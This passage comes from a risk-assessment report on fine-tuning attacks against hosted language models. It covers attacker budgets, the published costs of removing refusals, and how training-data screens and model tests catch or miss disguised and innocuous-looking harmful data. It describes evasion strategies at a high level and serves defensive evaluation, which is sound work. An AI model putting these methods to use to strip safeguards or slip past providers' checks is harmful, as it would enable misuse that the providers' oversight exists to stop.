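The same goes for the open-weight models that Microsoft offers for ordinary fine-tuning, including gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, a Qwen model and a small Mistral model. Restrictions on the hosted versions don't justify assuming a smaller attacker budget, because an attacker can download the model instead.

### How much training one job can buy

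The size of a supervised job follows from the data and the number of passes:

tokens trained = tokens in the dataset × passes

OpenAI and Microsoft both recommend starting with 50 examples. If each is 300 tokens long and the job makes three passes over them, the model trains on 45,000 tokens. At OpenAI's prices, that costs about $1.13 for GPT-4.1 and 23 cents for GPT-4.1 mini, assuming that OpenAI charges for every pass.

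At the other extreme, a customer could upload a file of Microsoft's maximum size, 512 MB. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so the file would hold at most about 128 million tokens. Three passes would make 384 million tokens and cost $9,600 at OpenAI's rate for GPT-4.1. Spending $1 million on a single job at that rate would take more than 300 passes. Neither company's description of the setting gives a maximum number of passes, but long before that point the model would stop learning anything new from the file and would mostly be memorising it.

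A standard rule of thumb converts tokens into computing work:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens trained

For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1, so this estimate uses Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 384 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in 112 hours, which costs $224 at $2 an hour.

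Training on the largest file Microsoft accepts would therefore cost less than $1,000, while the attacker in the gpt-oss study had at least $1 million for computing.

This limit reduces the attacker's budget for supervised training less drastically than it seems to, because most of the million dollars would have been useless anyway. At $25 per million tokens, it would pay for 40 billion tokens of training. Even with three passes over the data, the attacker would need over 13 billion tokens of relevant text to spend it all, and that much good material on a dangerous speciality is unlikely to exist. The attacker would normally run out of data long before running out of money, with or without the limit.

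### Reinforcement jobs cost time as well as money

Reinforcement fine-tuning can use much more computing power with the same amount of data, because the model generates the answers it is trained on, and each answer can include thousands of tokens of reasoning. In a log from a real o4-mini job in OpenAI's guide, one training step used about 500 answers, with an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens each.

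That step took 12 minutes. The job had 20 steps, so it would have taken about four hours if every step took as long. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of core training time, so the job would cost about $400, plus any charge for models used to score the answers.

At this rate, $1 million buys 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous training. An attacker could run several jobs at once, but that would produce several separately trained models rather than one model with more training. So where a provider sells training by the hour on hardware it controls, an attacker's deadline may limit the training more than their budget does. An attacker with $1 million and three months could spend only about $220,000 on any one model.

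This calculation uses the price of a service that OpenAI has since closed. Someone assessing GPT-5 on Microsoft's platform could repeat it with Microsoft's current price and the speed of an actual job.

### Limits per job and jobs in a row

Microsoft's customers, like those of OpenAI's supervised service, can start another job from an already tuned OpenAI model. A full-sized job costs $9,600, so an attacker with $1 million could run 104 in a row, each with new data.

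Microsoft's service makes it fairly convenient to train one model over several jobs. It saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data, and customers can deploy any of the last three or start another job from it. They can also copy checkpoints between subscriptions, so even a limit on total training per subscription might not limit the training that one model receives. To enforce such a limit, a provider would have to add up the training from every job that contributed to the model, across all subscriptions.

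Per-job limits can still help indirectly, because they force an attacker with a lot of data to go through the provider's checks many times. Suppose each job has an independent 2% chance of being caught. The chance of completing 100 jobs without being caught is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The real chance could be much higher, since a check that misses one file will probably miss similar ones. This effect matters mainly for capability training, which could need many jobs, because refusal removal may need only one.

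### What limits on settings achieve

Attackers on a hosted service can't choose every detail of the training, but the settings they control allow a lot of training. Microsoft's automatic setting makes the batch size 0.2% of the number of examples. A customer with 5,000 examples gets batches of 10, and one with 50,000 gets batches of 100, so both get 500 updates per pass, or 1,500 over three passes. An ordinary job on default settings therefore exceeds even the higher figure, 1,000 iterations, in the rule of thumb that Zloczower and colleagues quote.

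Capping a single setting would probably do little to limit how far training can move a model's weights, which depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. If a provider halves the highest learning rate it allows, a customer can mostly offset that by doubling the number of passes over the training data. Microsoft suggests trying learning rates between 0.02 and 0.2 times the original training rate, but this is advice on getting good results, not a safety limit.

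Microsoft also limits which numbers the training can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The weights are arranged in large grids called matrices, and LoRA builds the correction to a matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, determines how complicated the correction can be. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 16 contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

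In principle, LoRA restrains capability training more than refusal removal, because a small correction can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge. Researchers have disabled refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and removing one direction from a matrix's output takes only a rank-one correction, the simplest kind. In practice, LoRA may not restrain capability training much either. Microsoft tells customers that the method makes training cheaper without significantly affecting performance, and a model has hundreds of such matrices, so the corrections add up to millions of adjustable numbers. An assessor should not assume a smaller attacker budget because of LoRA without testing how much it hinders an attacker on the task in question.

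### Which methods a customer can use

The training methods customers can use matter more than the settings. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker has to supply the right answers, which requires a person who already knows them or a model that can produce them. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires only a way to score the model's attempts. Capability training of gpt-oss relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and the team's one brief attempt to add cybersecurity skill by supervised training did not raise scores.

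Since OpenAI retired o4-mini, customers of its own service can use only supervised and preference training. This is some reason to assume less capability training there.

The same assumption would be wrong for a service that sells reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer chooses the grader, which can compare an answer with a reference text, run the customer's Python script or use a score from another model. A plain text comparison is enough for the many technical questions that have short, known answers. OpenAI's guide for o4-mini also explains how to train a model to use tools, which was part of the biology training in the gpt-oss study. If Microsoft's GPT-5 service offers the same features, an approved customer can use roughly the same kind of training as OpenAI's team did, though without the team's datasets or in-house techniques.

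Reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a task at which the model never succeeds. This limit depends on the model rather than the service, so it applies equally to an attacker with downloaded weights and is no reason to assume a smaller budget for a hosted model. It also becomes less of an obstacle as models improve, because a stronger model will succeed at least occasionally at more tasks.

### Do the caps justify a smaller budget?

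For capability training, the caps can justify assuming a smaller budget, but only if the caps on data volume are tight. Microsoft tells customers that each doubling of the dataset can bring a similar gain in quality. If that holds for a dangerous task, lowering the maximum dataset size from 100,000 examples to 50,000 deprives the attacker of one such gain, and lowering it from 50,000 to 1,000 would remove between five and six more. OpenAI's limit of 50,000 examples for reinforcement jobs was far too high to make much difference, since the company advised customers to start with between several dozen and a few hundred. Microsoft's file limit is probably too high as well, at least for attackers whose data would fit into one file.

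None of these caps would do much to prevent refusal removal. Ten examples were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, although Microsoft warns customers that ten are too few to change a model's responses noticeably. To rule out training on that scale, a provider would have to cap jobs at a few thousand tokens, which would make the service useless to almost all honest customers. An assessor should therefore assume that an attacker can buy all the training they need to remove refusals, and that any protection must come from the provider's checks on training data, finished models and how those models are used.

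The firmest limit is not to offer fine-tuning on the strongest model. Attackers can get more out of a service with more money, more accounts and better-disguised data, but they still can't train GPT-6.2 Astra if no company sells training on it. The capability-training budget for that model is then zero, unless someone steals the weights or obtains private access. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how well a check works or how many attempts an attacker would make.

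Older models that customers can fine-tune can still be dangerous. Suppose that, without refusals, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and an older model could complete 25, or 35 after all the training the service allows. Fine-tuning the older model doesn't raise the most an attacker could achieve with the provider's models, which is still 60. But if strong safeguards keep nearly everyone from using the newer model for those tasks, and a one-dollar training job removes the older model's refusals, the older model could be the more serious risk. The provider needs to assess each tunable model separately, using the methods and amounts of training that customers can buy for it.

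An attacker may also be able to narrow the gap between the two models on a particular task. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning recommends training a smaller model on a large model's answers, and says that the smaller one can then perform similarly on a specific task. An attacker could ask the newest model harmless-looking technical questions and use the answers to train an older model that no longer refuses. The newest model's safeguards would still block openly dangerous questions, so this would work best for general skills such as troubleshooting. A test of the older model should therefore let the attacker train it on data written by the best model on sale at the time of the test, even if that model came out long after the older one.

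## What removing safeguards through hosted services has cost

Limiting the amount of training does little to stop an attacker from removing a model's refusals, so the price of removing them depends mainly on how hard it is to get past the provider's checks. Researchers have removed refusals from hosted models with training jobs that cost between 20 cents and about $50. These prices are for single jobs, and a real attack is likely to cost more.

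### From 20 cents to $50

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful test requests whose answers received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples raised it only slightly more, to 91.8%.

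The 20-cent price predates today's checks. OpenAI already screened training data in 2023, but as far as the researchers knew, their attacks didn't trigger the screening. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing and thought it might add protections. By June 2025, OpenAI's job log included a safety evaluation, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, still uses the 20-cent figure to argue that restricting open-weight models misses the real problem. Hosted models may be vulnerable too, as the paper argues, but an assessor shouldn't use 20 cents as a current price.

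The best later figure comes from *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025), by FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. It reports that fine-tuning removed almost all refusals from the strongest tunable models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with jobs that cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours on average. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, gives harmfulness scores for four models, three of them closed. Before training, the models refused almost everything and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, they all scored above 80%.

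| Service | Models attacked | Screened training data at the time? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4 retired; the rest shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | All past their retirement dates |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | Retired |

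The strongest model a company let customers fine-tune was not always close to its best. Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model of its generation, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Amazon stopped accepting new training jobs for it in most regions in March 2026, when it entered the "Legacy" stage described in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Google Cloud retired the Gemini 1.5 models in 2025 and set 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's models will remain available a little longer through Microsoft, which plans to keep tuned copies of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

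The rise from 20 cents to $50 doesn't mean that checks made attacks 250 times more expensive, because $50 is roughly what an honest customer might pay for a medium-sized job. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports costs of $17.42 and $37.95 for training GPT-4o mini on two ordinary datasets. FAR.AI's jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on H100 chips, or 50 cents per chip at $2 an hour, but those models were much smaller.

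### Costs missing from the job price

FAR.AI's $50 figure is an average over the jobs in its experiments, which compared strong methods with weak ones. It is therefore the average price of an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

The training fee may be only a small part of the total cost. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) put the cost of removing GPT-4's refusals at under $245, including labour. Preparing the data cost $180, and the training cost an estimated $63. Preparing the same data and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it would have cost about $182, of which only $2.10 would have gone to OpenAI. Neither total includes the time spent working out the method.

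Developing an attack can take considerable time. Members of FAR.AI's team had been attacking OpenAI's fine-tuning service since 2023, and they tested more than 30 versions of their attack for the February 2025 report. An approach that got past OpenAI's screening failed at Amazon until they changed it. With that experience, they needed only ten minutes of engineering time to remove GPT-4.1's refusals, and less than an hour including training. A newcomer without a published method would probably take much longer.

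A simple formula separates the one-off costs from the repeated ones:

expected attack cost = S + c / p

Here S is the cost of finding a method and preparing the data, c is the cost of one attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt works. Suppose a skilled engineer spends 80 hours on the search at $100 an hour, each attempt costs $50 in job fees, and one in five succeeds. The expected cost is $8,000 + $250 = $8,250, and the fees are only 3% of it. If someone then publishes the method and S falls to $200, the next attacker can expect to pay $450. An attacker with $5,000 could therefore afford the attack only after the method was published.

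In the same example, a better data check that halves the success rate adds only $250 to the expected cost. So for refusal removal, checks achieve little by making attackers pay for more attempts. They achieve much more if attackers run out of attempts, but the formula doesn't cover that case because it assumes an attacker can keep trying.

The risk of being identified is harder to price, and none of these studies estimates it. Researchers work under their own names and lose an afternoon if a job is blocked. Someone planning a serious crime has to open an account, pay for training and submit incriminating material to a company that may keep records. A failed attempt could expose the plan. This may deter some attackers more than a bill of several thousand dollars would, but someone using a stolen identity and card has less to fear.

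Reported costs can overstate what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI ran many jobs to compare methods fairly across models, but an attacker needs only one tuned model that works. An attacker may also care about only one topic and accept a model that still refuses requests about everything else.

The figures also don't include training the model in new capabilities. Qi and colleagues never trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the specific tasks it later helped with, and in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) they infer that fine-tuning exposed behaviour the model was already capable of.

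### What a harmfulness score measures

Scores such as 88.8% and 80% mostly measure whether a model cooperates. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's rules on prohibited uses, then had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 by how far it broke those rules. The 88.8% is the share of answers rated 5.

FAR.AI used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 60 harmful requests in six categories. Another language model judges whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score works roughly like this:

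score = 0 if the model refuses, otherwise (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A vague answer rated 2 on both measures gets a final score of 0.25, and a detailed, confident answer rated 5 on both gets 1. The formula doesn't measure accuracy. A model could explain how to repair a boiler by naming every valve and giving exact pressures, all of them wrong, and still get full marks from a judge who knew nothing about boilers. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT can detect a direct, lucid answer but doesn't check whether the answer is correct or complete.

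To be of real help with a weapon, a model has to give correct information, cover the steps that the attacker can't work out alone, and help when something goes wrong. The retrained gpt-oss, for example, refused almost nothing but still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Automated judges can be wrong even about whether a model cooperated. In one of FAR.AI's tests, an automated jailbreak turned a question about faking symptoms to get a prescription into one about a fictional character seeking relief. The answer was of little use to someone trying to fake symptoms, but StrongREJECT gave it a high harmfulness score.

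Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a cruder error. They trained small open-weight models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions, then tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered the requests with a single letter. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these useless answers unsafe. The researchers also found that harmfulness ratings and refusal rates could disagree, so a conclusion about safety could depend on the choice of judge. These findings don't overturn FAR.AI's results, because the researchers didn't test StrongREJECT and FAR.AI's team read a sample of answers to check that they were detailed. But an assessor should be wary of any harmfulness score reported with neither sample answers nor a test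 of the model's ability.

### Why attackers need to preserve a model's ability

An attacker who removes a model's refusals may gain nothing if the process also damages the model. FAR.AI produced one version of an open-weight DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped sharply, which the harmfulness score did not reflect.

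A hosted model is worth attacking only if it remains more capable than the best open-weight model after the attack. Suppose a hosted model could complete 60 of 100 tasks if it never refused, and the best open-weight model can complete 50. If fine-tuning the hosted model lowers its score by more than 10 tasks, the attacker would do better to download the open-weight model, which also involves no checks or monitoring.

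Murphy and colleagues tested for such damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. Three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well after the researchers' strongest kind of attack as before it, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. This is good evidence that an attacker can often preserve a model's general knowledge, but weaker evidence about long practical tasks, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still lose track of a project with many steps.

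Preserving ability is also the main advantage of fine-tuning over jailbreak prompts, which cost almost nothing. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, but Murphy and colleagues cite earlier findings that the prompts best at getting answers usually make those answers worse. In their own tests, several strong jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.8 or more for their best fine-tuning attacks. So an attacker may have a reason to pay for fine-tuning even when free jailbreaks are available, but only until someone finds a jailbreak that doesn't degrade the answers.

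### Whether published methods stay cheap

According to Murphy and colleagues, modern screening blocks some of the attacks in earlier research, while others only partly remove refusals or make the model's answers worse. They therefore consider studies of older closed models a poor guide to newer services.

Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit weights directly had less effect on recent open-weight models than on earlier ones. A customer of a hosted service can't edit weights, so this result has little bearing on the price there, but it does show that a method that works on one model may work less well on its successor.

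In FAR.AI's experience, however, publishing an approach did not lead providers to close it off within a few months, at least between February and July 2025, although they may have blocked particular versions of it. The team discovered its general approach in 2024 and described a variant in February 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April, and by July the team had removed its refusals too. The researchers also found that several newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

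Removing safeguards may have been cheap partly because providers weren't trying very hard to prevent it. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that developers barely seemed to be defending their tunable models. If so, a provider that has since improved its checks may have raised the cost. But screening has limits, because attackers can adapt their training data to whatever it looks for.

None of these studies tests reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on Microsoft's service, so the price of an attack there is unknown. It could be close to $50 or far higher. A provider can learn much about the price cheaply by trying the published methods on its current service. At $50 a job, 20 attempts would cost $1,000 in training fees. If any attempt works, the provider has a rough upper limit on the price for an attacker who knows that method. A skilled attacker may still find another method even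 if all the published ones fail.

### Should assessors assume that the safeguards are gone?

FAR.AI recommends that developers treat every tunable model, open or closed, as if they were also releasing its "evil twin", a version with the same abilities and no refusals. It says they should test a model before and after adding safeguards, include fine-tuning attacks in those tests, and assess the risk as if the model would help with any request to the best of its ability. The July 2025 paper also recommends that they show the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

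This advice is sound for estimating capability, and developers who run helpful-only tests already follow much of it. The price evidence also supports it, because almost anyone with a serious plan could afford to remove a model's refusals, even at several times $50 per success.

The last demand is harder to justify for a hosted model, because refusals are only one of its safeguards. The provider can still monitor customers' questions and the model's answers, block harmful answers and shut down the tuned model. A filter that runs separately keeps working however the customer trains the model. Murphy and colleagues concede in the February report that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the closed models against their attacks.

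FAR.AI responds that filters raise the skill an attacker needs but can't guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. That is a good reason to demand evidence that monitoring works, but not to disregard it entirely. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to focus on overseeing how people use models after customising them, and a hosted provider is much better placed to do this than the developer of an open-weight model. An assessor can therefore accept FAR.AI's assumption about refusals and still give a hosted service credit for monitoring, if tests show that the monitoring catches misuse of tuned models.

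## Screening the training data

Before training starts, the provider's software checks the customer's file and rejects it if too much of the content looks harmful. This stops crude attacks, such as uploading ten openly harmful examples. It is much less effective against an attacker who disguises the data, and making the check stricter soon blocks honest customers too.

### How a screen works

A screen consists of a classifier, a threshold and a rule for the whole file. The classifier is a model that scores one example at a time for each type of harm. The screen flags any example with a score above the threshold, and the rule sets how many flagged examples make the job fail.

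OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that any developer can use for free. It scores text in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI reports an accuracy score for each category, where 1 means that some threshold would flag every harmful example and no harmless ones. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The two illicit categories, which are closest to the misuse that concerns risk assessors, score 0.747 and 0.725. These results date from September 2024. Comparisons between categories are rough because the scores depend partly on how common each type of harm was in the test data.

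Microsoft screens for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. It sets the severity threshold, and customers can't change it, even if they have changed the content filters on their own models. If any of the data exceeds the threshold, the whole job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which types of harm it found and asks them to fix the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of these checks, which protects customers' privacy but may leave investigators with little evidence of a failed attack.

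OpenAI has published less about its rule. Its 2023 launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, said that training data would go through its public moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes a more recent rejection for "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few flagged examples, but the company doesn't publish the limit.

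The service screens images differently. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, it leaves out those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and trains on the rest.

### What a screen catches

Let c be the probability that the screen flags an openly harmful example. (This is not the c in the earlier cost formula, which was the cost of an attempt.) If a single flag fails the job, and each example has an independent chance of getting one, a file with k openly harmful examples escapes with probability

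P(escape) = (1 − c)ᵏ

With c = 0.5 and k = 10, the chance that all ten harmful examples pass the screen is about 0.1%. Even a classifier that misses half of all harmful examples would therefore almost always stop the crudest form of the ten-example attack.

Real values of c vary widely. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through several classifiers. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. Two other widely used tools, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged 4 and 6 of the requests. Their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst possible rating. At the moderation tool's rate for requests, c = 0.17, all ten examples in a set of ten would escape about 16% of the time.

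OpenAI's screen let all 100 examples through. If it had a 17% chance of flagging each example and rejected any file with at least one flag, it would almost certainly have rejected the file. Qi and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had set the screen to flag much less than its public tool did.

Screening soon became stricter for OpenAI's stronger models. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that the filter on GPT-4's fine-tuning service blocked openly harmful datasets that had worked on GPT-3.5. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's screen also blocked openly harmful training data for GPT-4o.

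Disguising the data can reduce c sharply. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples, but only 7 of 100 disguised ones. If one flag were enough to reject a file, then at c = 0.07 a file of ten examples would pass 48% of the time, and a file of 100 would pass 0.07% of the time. A strict rule can therefore partly make up for a weak classifier.

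The formula probably overstates how well screens work, because examples in one file, like repeated jobs from one attacker, tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the screen flags either all of them or none, and the file passes with probability 1 − c, however many examples it contains. With c = 0.5, that probability is 50%, rather than the 0.1% the formula gives.

### Why a stricter screen blocks honest customers

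Classifiers also flag harmless examples by mistake. If this happens to each honest example with probability f, and one flag fails the job, an honest job of n examples fails with probability

P(false block) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A classifier that wrongly flags one honest example in 10,000 would be very accurate, but an honest job with 5,000 examples would still fail 39% of the time. The table gives the chance of failure for three rates of wrong flags.

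| Examples in the file | 1 in 1,000 wrongly flagged | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% | 4.9% |

To block no more than 1% of honest jobs with 5,000 examples each, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one example in 500,000. The provider can raise the threshold to reduce wrong flags, but the classifier will then miss more harmful examples, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

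Alternatively, the provider can tolerate a few flags, for example by rejecting a file only if the screen flags more than five examples. If the screen wrongly flagged one in 10,000 examples, fewer than one in 50,000 honest jobs of this size would fail. But if an attacker put ten openly harmful examples into such a file, and the screen caught each with probability 0.5, the file would pass about half the time. The 2024 tests on GPT-4o fit this pattern. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's screen blocked a harmful dataset but accepted one in which only a small share of the examples was harmful, and training on that dataset removed most of the model's refusals.

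A provider could also drop the flagged examples and train on the rest, as OpenAI does with images. Honest customers then lose a little data instead of the whole job. But this is a weak defence against refusal removal. If an attacker uploads 100 harmful examples and the screen drops 87, the model still trains on 13, and ten were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Developers have complained about false blocks. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic reported that OpenAI's service had rejected a file for training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, although the same task had worked on GPT-3.5. The service also rejected a public benchmark of Twitter posts that the academic tried next. Another customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged, but the screen still blocked the file. The error message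 didn't identify the offending lines, so some customers uploaded their data in pieces to find out what would pass. The poster of *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs with the same data and slightly different formatting, and only one passed.

Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reports that Microsoft rejected a file for violence even after he had removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The data included dialogue from films and television. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025), whose organisation had permission to change its content filters, describes a job that still failed because of 70 flags for violence. The organisation needed the flagged data to train a classifier. A company that wants a model to recognise violent content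 has to train it on examples, so a screen that only looks for such content will keep rejecting this kind of customer.

We can't tell from these reports how often false blocks happen, because people whose jobs succeed have no reason to post and readers can't inspect the data. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a customer, wguo6358, complained that images from industrial sites had been rejected, but later noticed that some of them contained human faces, which OpenAI prohibits. Another customer in the thread estimated that the screen had wrongly rejected about 100 of 22,000 images. An OpenAI employee confirmed in the thread that the checks sometimes block images by mistake, but gave no rate.

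False blocks also limit how severely a provider can punish a rejected upload. Suppose one job in 10,000 is malicious and the screen blocks 1% of honest jobs. The screen would block about 100 honest customers for every attacker it catches. A provider that closed accounts after one rejection would mostly expel honest customers, so it has to let people try again, which also lets attackers try again. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that an organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations, but doesn't specify whether rejected training files count.

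### When every example is harmless

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, showed that checks on single examples cannot catch a dataset whose examples are each harmless alone but together teach the model to give harmful help. In the formula, c is zero, so the file escapes no matter how many examples it contains. The researchers used multiple-choice questions in their tests, and they consider other attacks more practical for now. For an assessor, the result mainly rules out assuming that a better classifier of single examples will eventually catch such datasets.

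Ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals, and a screen for harmful content can't catch it because nothing in it is harmful. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The damage was greater in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, where harmless datasets passed the filter and raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that purely harmless examples could still weaken safety training in the models they tested.

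One response is to judge the dataset as a whole. A human or AI reviewer looks for patterns across the examples and considers what a model would learn from them. Wrong flags also don't add up across examples, because the reviewer gives one verdict per file. A review that wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate files would also reject 1% of the large ones, unless large files are harder to judge.

So far, screening the training data has not been enough on its own. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that an AI auditor that could see only the training data caught 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Davies and colleagues add that training sets can be very large, that attackers can make suspicious patterns harder to spot, and that thorough audits are expensive and prone to false alarms.

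More capable models should help detect some disguised data. Davies and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised harmful material from older disguised attacks much more often than o1-mini, the smaller model they normally used as a monitor. Using a strong model need not be prohibitively expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, reading the largest file that Microsoft accepts would cost $256, compared with $9,600 to train GPT-4.1 on it. Most files are far smaller, and a 50-example file would cost a few cents to read.

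A provider can also change the training to reduce harm without identifying the harmful files. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. With 100 harmful examples, adding 100 refusal examples reduced the share of answers with the worst rating from 91.8% to 23.0%. They also tested ten examples that no screen, including the GPT-4 judge, had flagged, and adding ten refusal examples cut the share from 87.3% to 13.0%. The tuned models were still less safe than the original. Adding refusal examples does not block any honest customers, although it could make their models refuse more than they want.

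*Antibody* (2026) describes a similar defence that reduces the influence of harmful examples during training. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and traced the trained model's harmful answers back to the harmful examples with almost perfect accuracy. This tracing method needs a harmful answer to start from, so it would help a provider investigate an attack but not stop one at upload.

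Providers will probably need to combine several of these defences. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks aimed at another.

### What screening costs an attacker

Screening adds little to an attacker's bill, since Microsoft doesn't charge for rejected jobs. OpenAI billed reinforcement jobs only for time in the core training loop, so a file that failed the screen should also have cost nothing. Suppose an attacker needs 20 attempts to get a file accepted and spends half an hour changing it after each rejection. That takes about ten hours, worth about $1,000 at $100 an hour, and the attacker pays a fee only for the job that runs.

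Screening mainly raises the skill an attacker needs, because they have to disguise the data so that it passes the screen and still removes the model's refusals. Someone who can only collect harmful questions and answers will probably fail, however much money they have.

Providers can slow the search by revealing less. The OpenAI employee in the image thread said the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. Microsoft names the types of harm, which helps honest customers but also shows attackers what to change. Attackers could first test their data with OpenAI's free moderation tool, but the customers' complaints suggest that this would be unreliable. The poster of *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked a dataset with the tool at a very strict threshold and found nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file.

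For refusal removal, an assessor should therefore assume that the screen raises the skill and time an attack requires, but leave the estimate of the attacker's money unchanged. The effect on skill and time could be large for an attacker with no technical background and close to zero for one who already has a working method. The assessor would have to re-estimate it whenever someone publishes a method that beats the current screen.

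Capability training gets past these screens much more easily. None of Microsoft's four harm types covers technical biology or chemistry, and a file of laboratory protocols can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a drug company. One of the benign datasets in the study by Egler and colleagues concerned the role of proteins in disease. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file doesn't contain the answers that the model is trained on. A provider could add a classifier for specialist science or hacking, but it would flag many files from biotechnology and security companies, which have good reasons to train a model on that material.

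## Testing the tuned model before the customer can use it

If a file passes the screen, the provider still tests the tuned model. It sends the model harmful requests, scores the answers and withholds the model if too many are harmful. The test can catch problems that weren't visible in the data, such as the loss of refusals that sometimes follows training on ordinary instructions. It is much less effective against an attacker whose model misbehaves only under conditions that the provider doesn't test.

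### Microsoft's and OpenAI's tests

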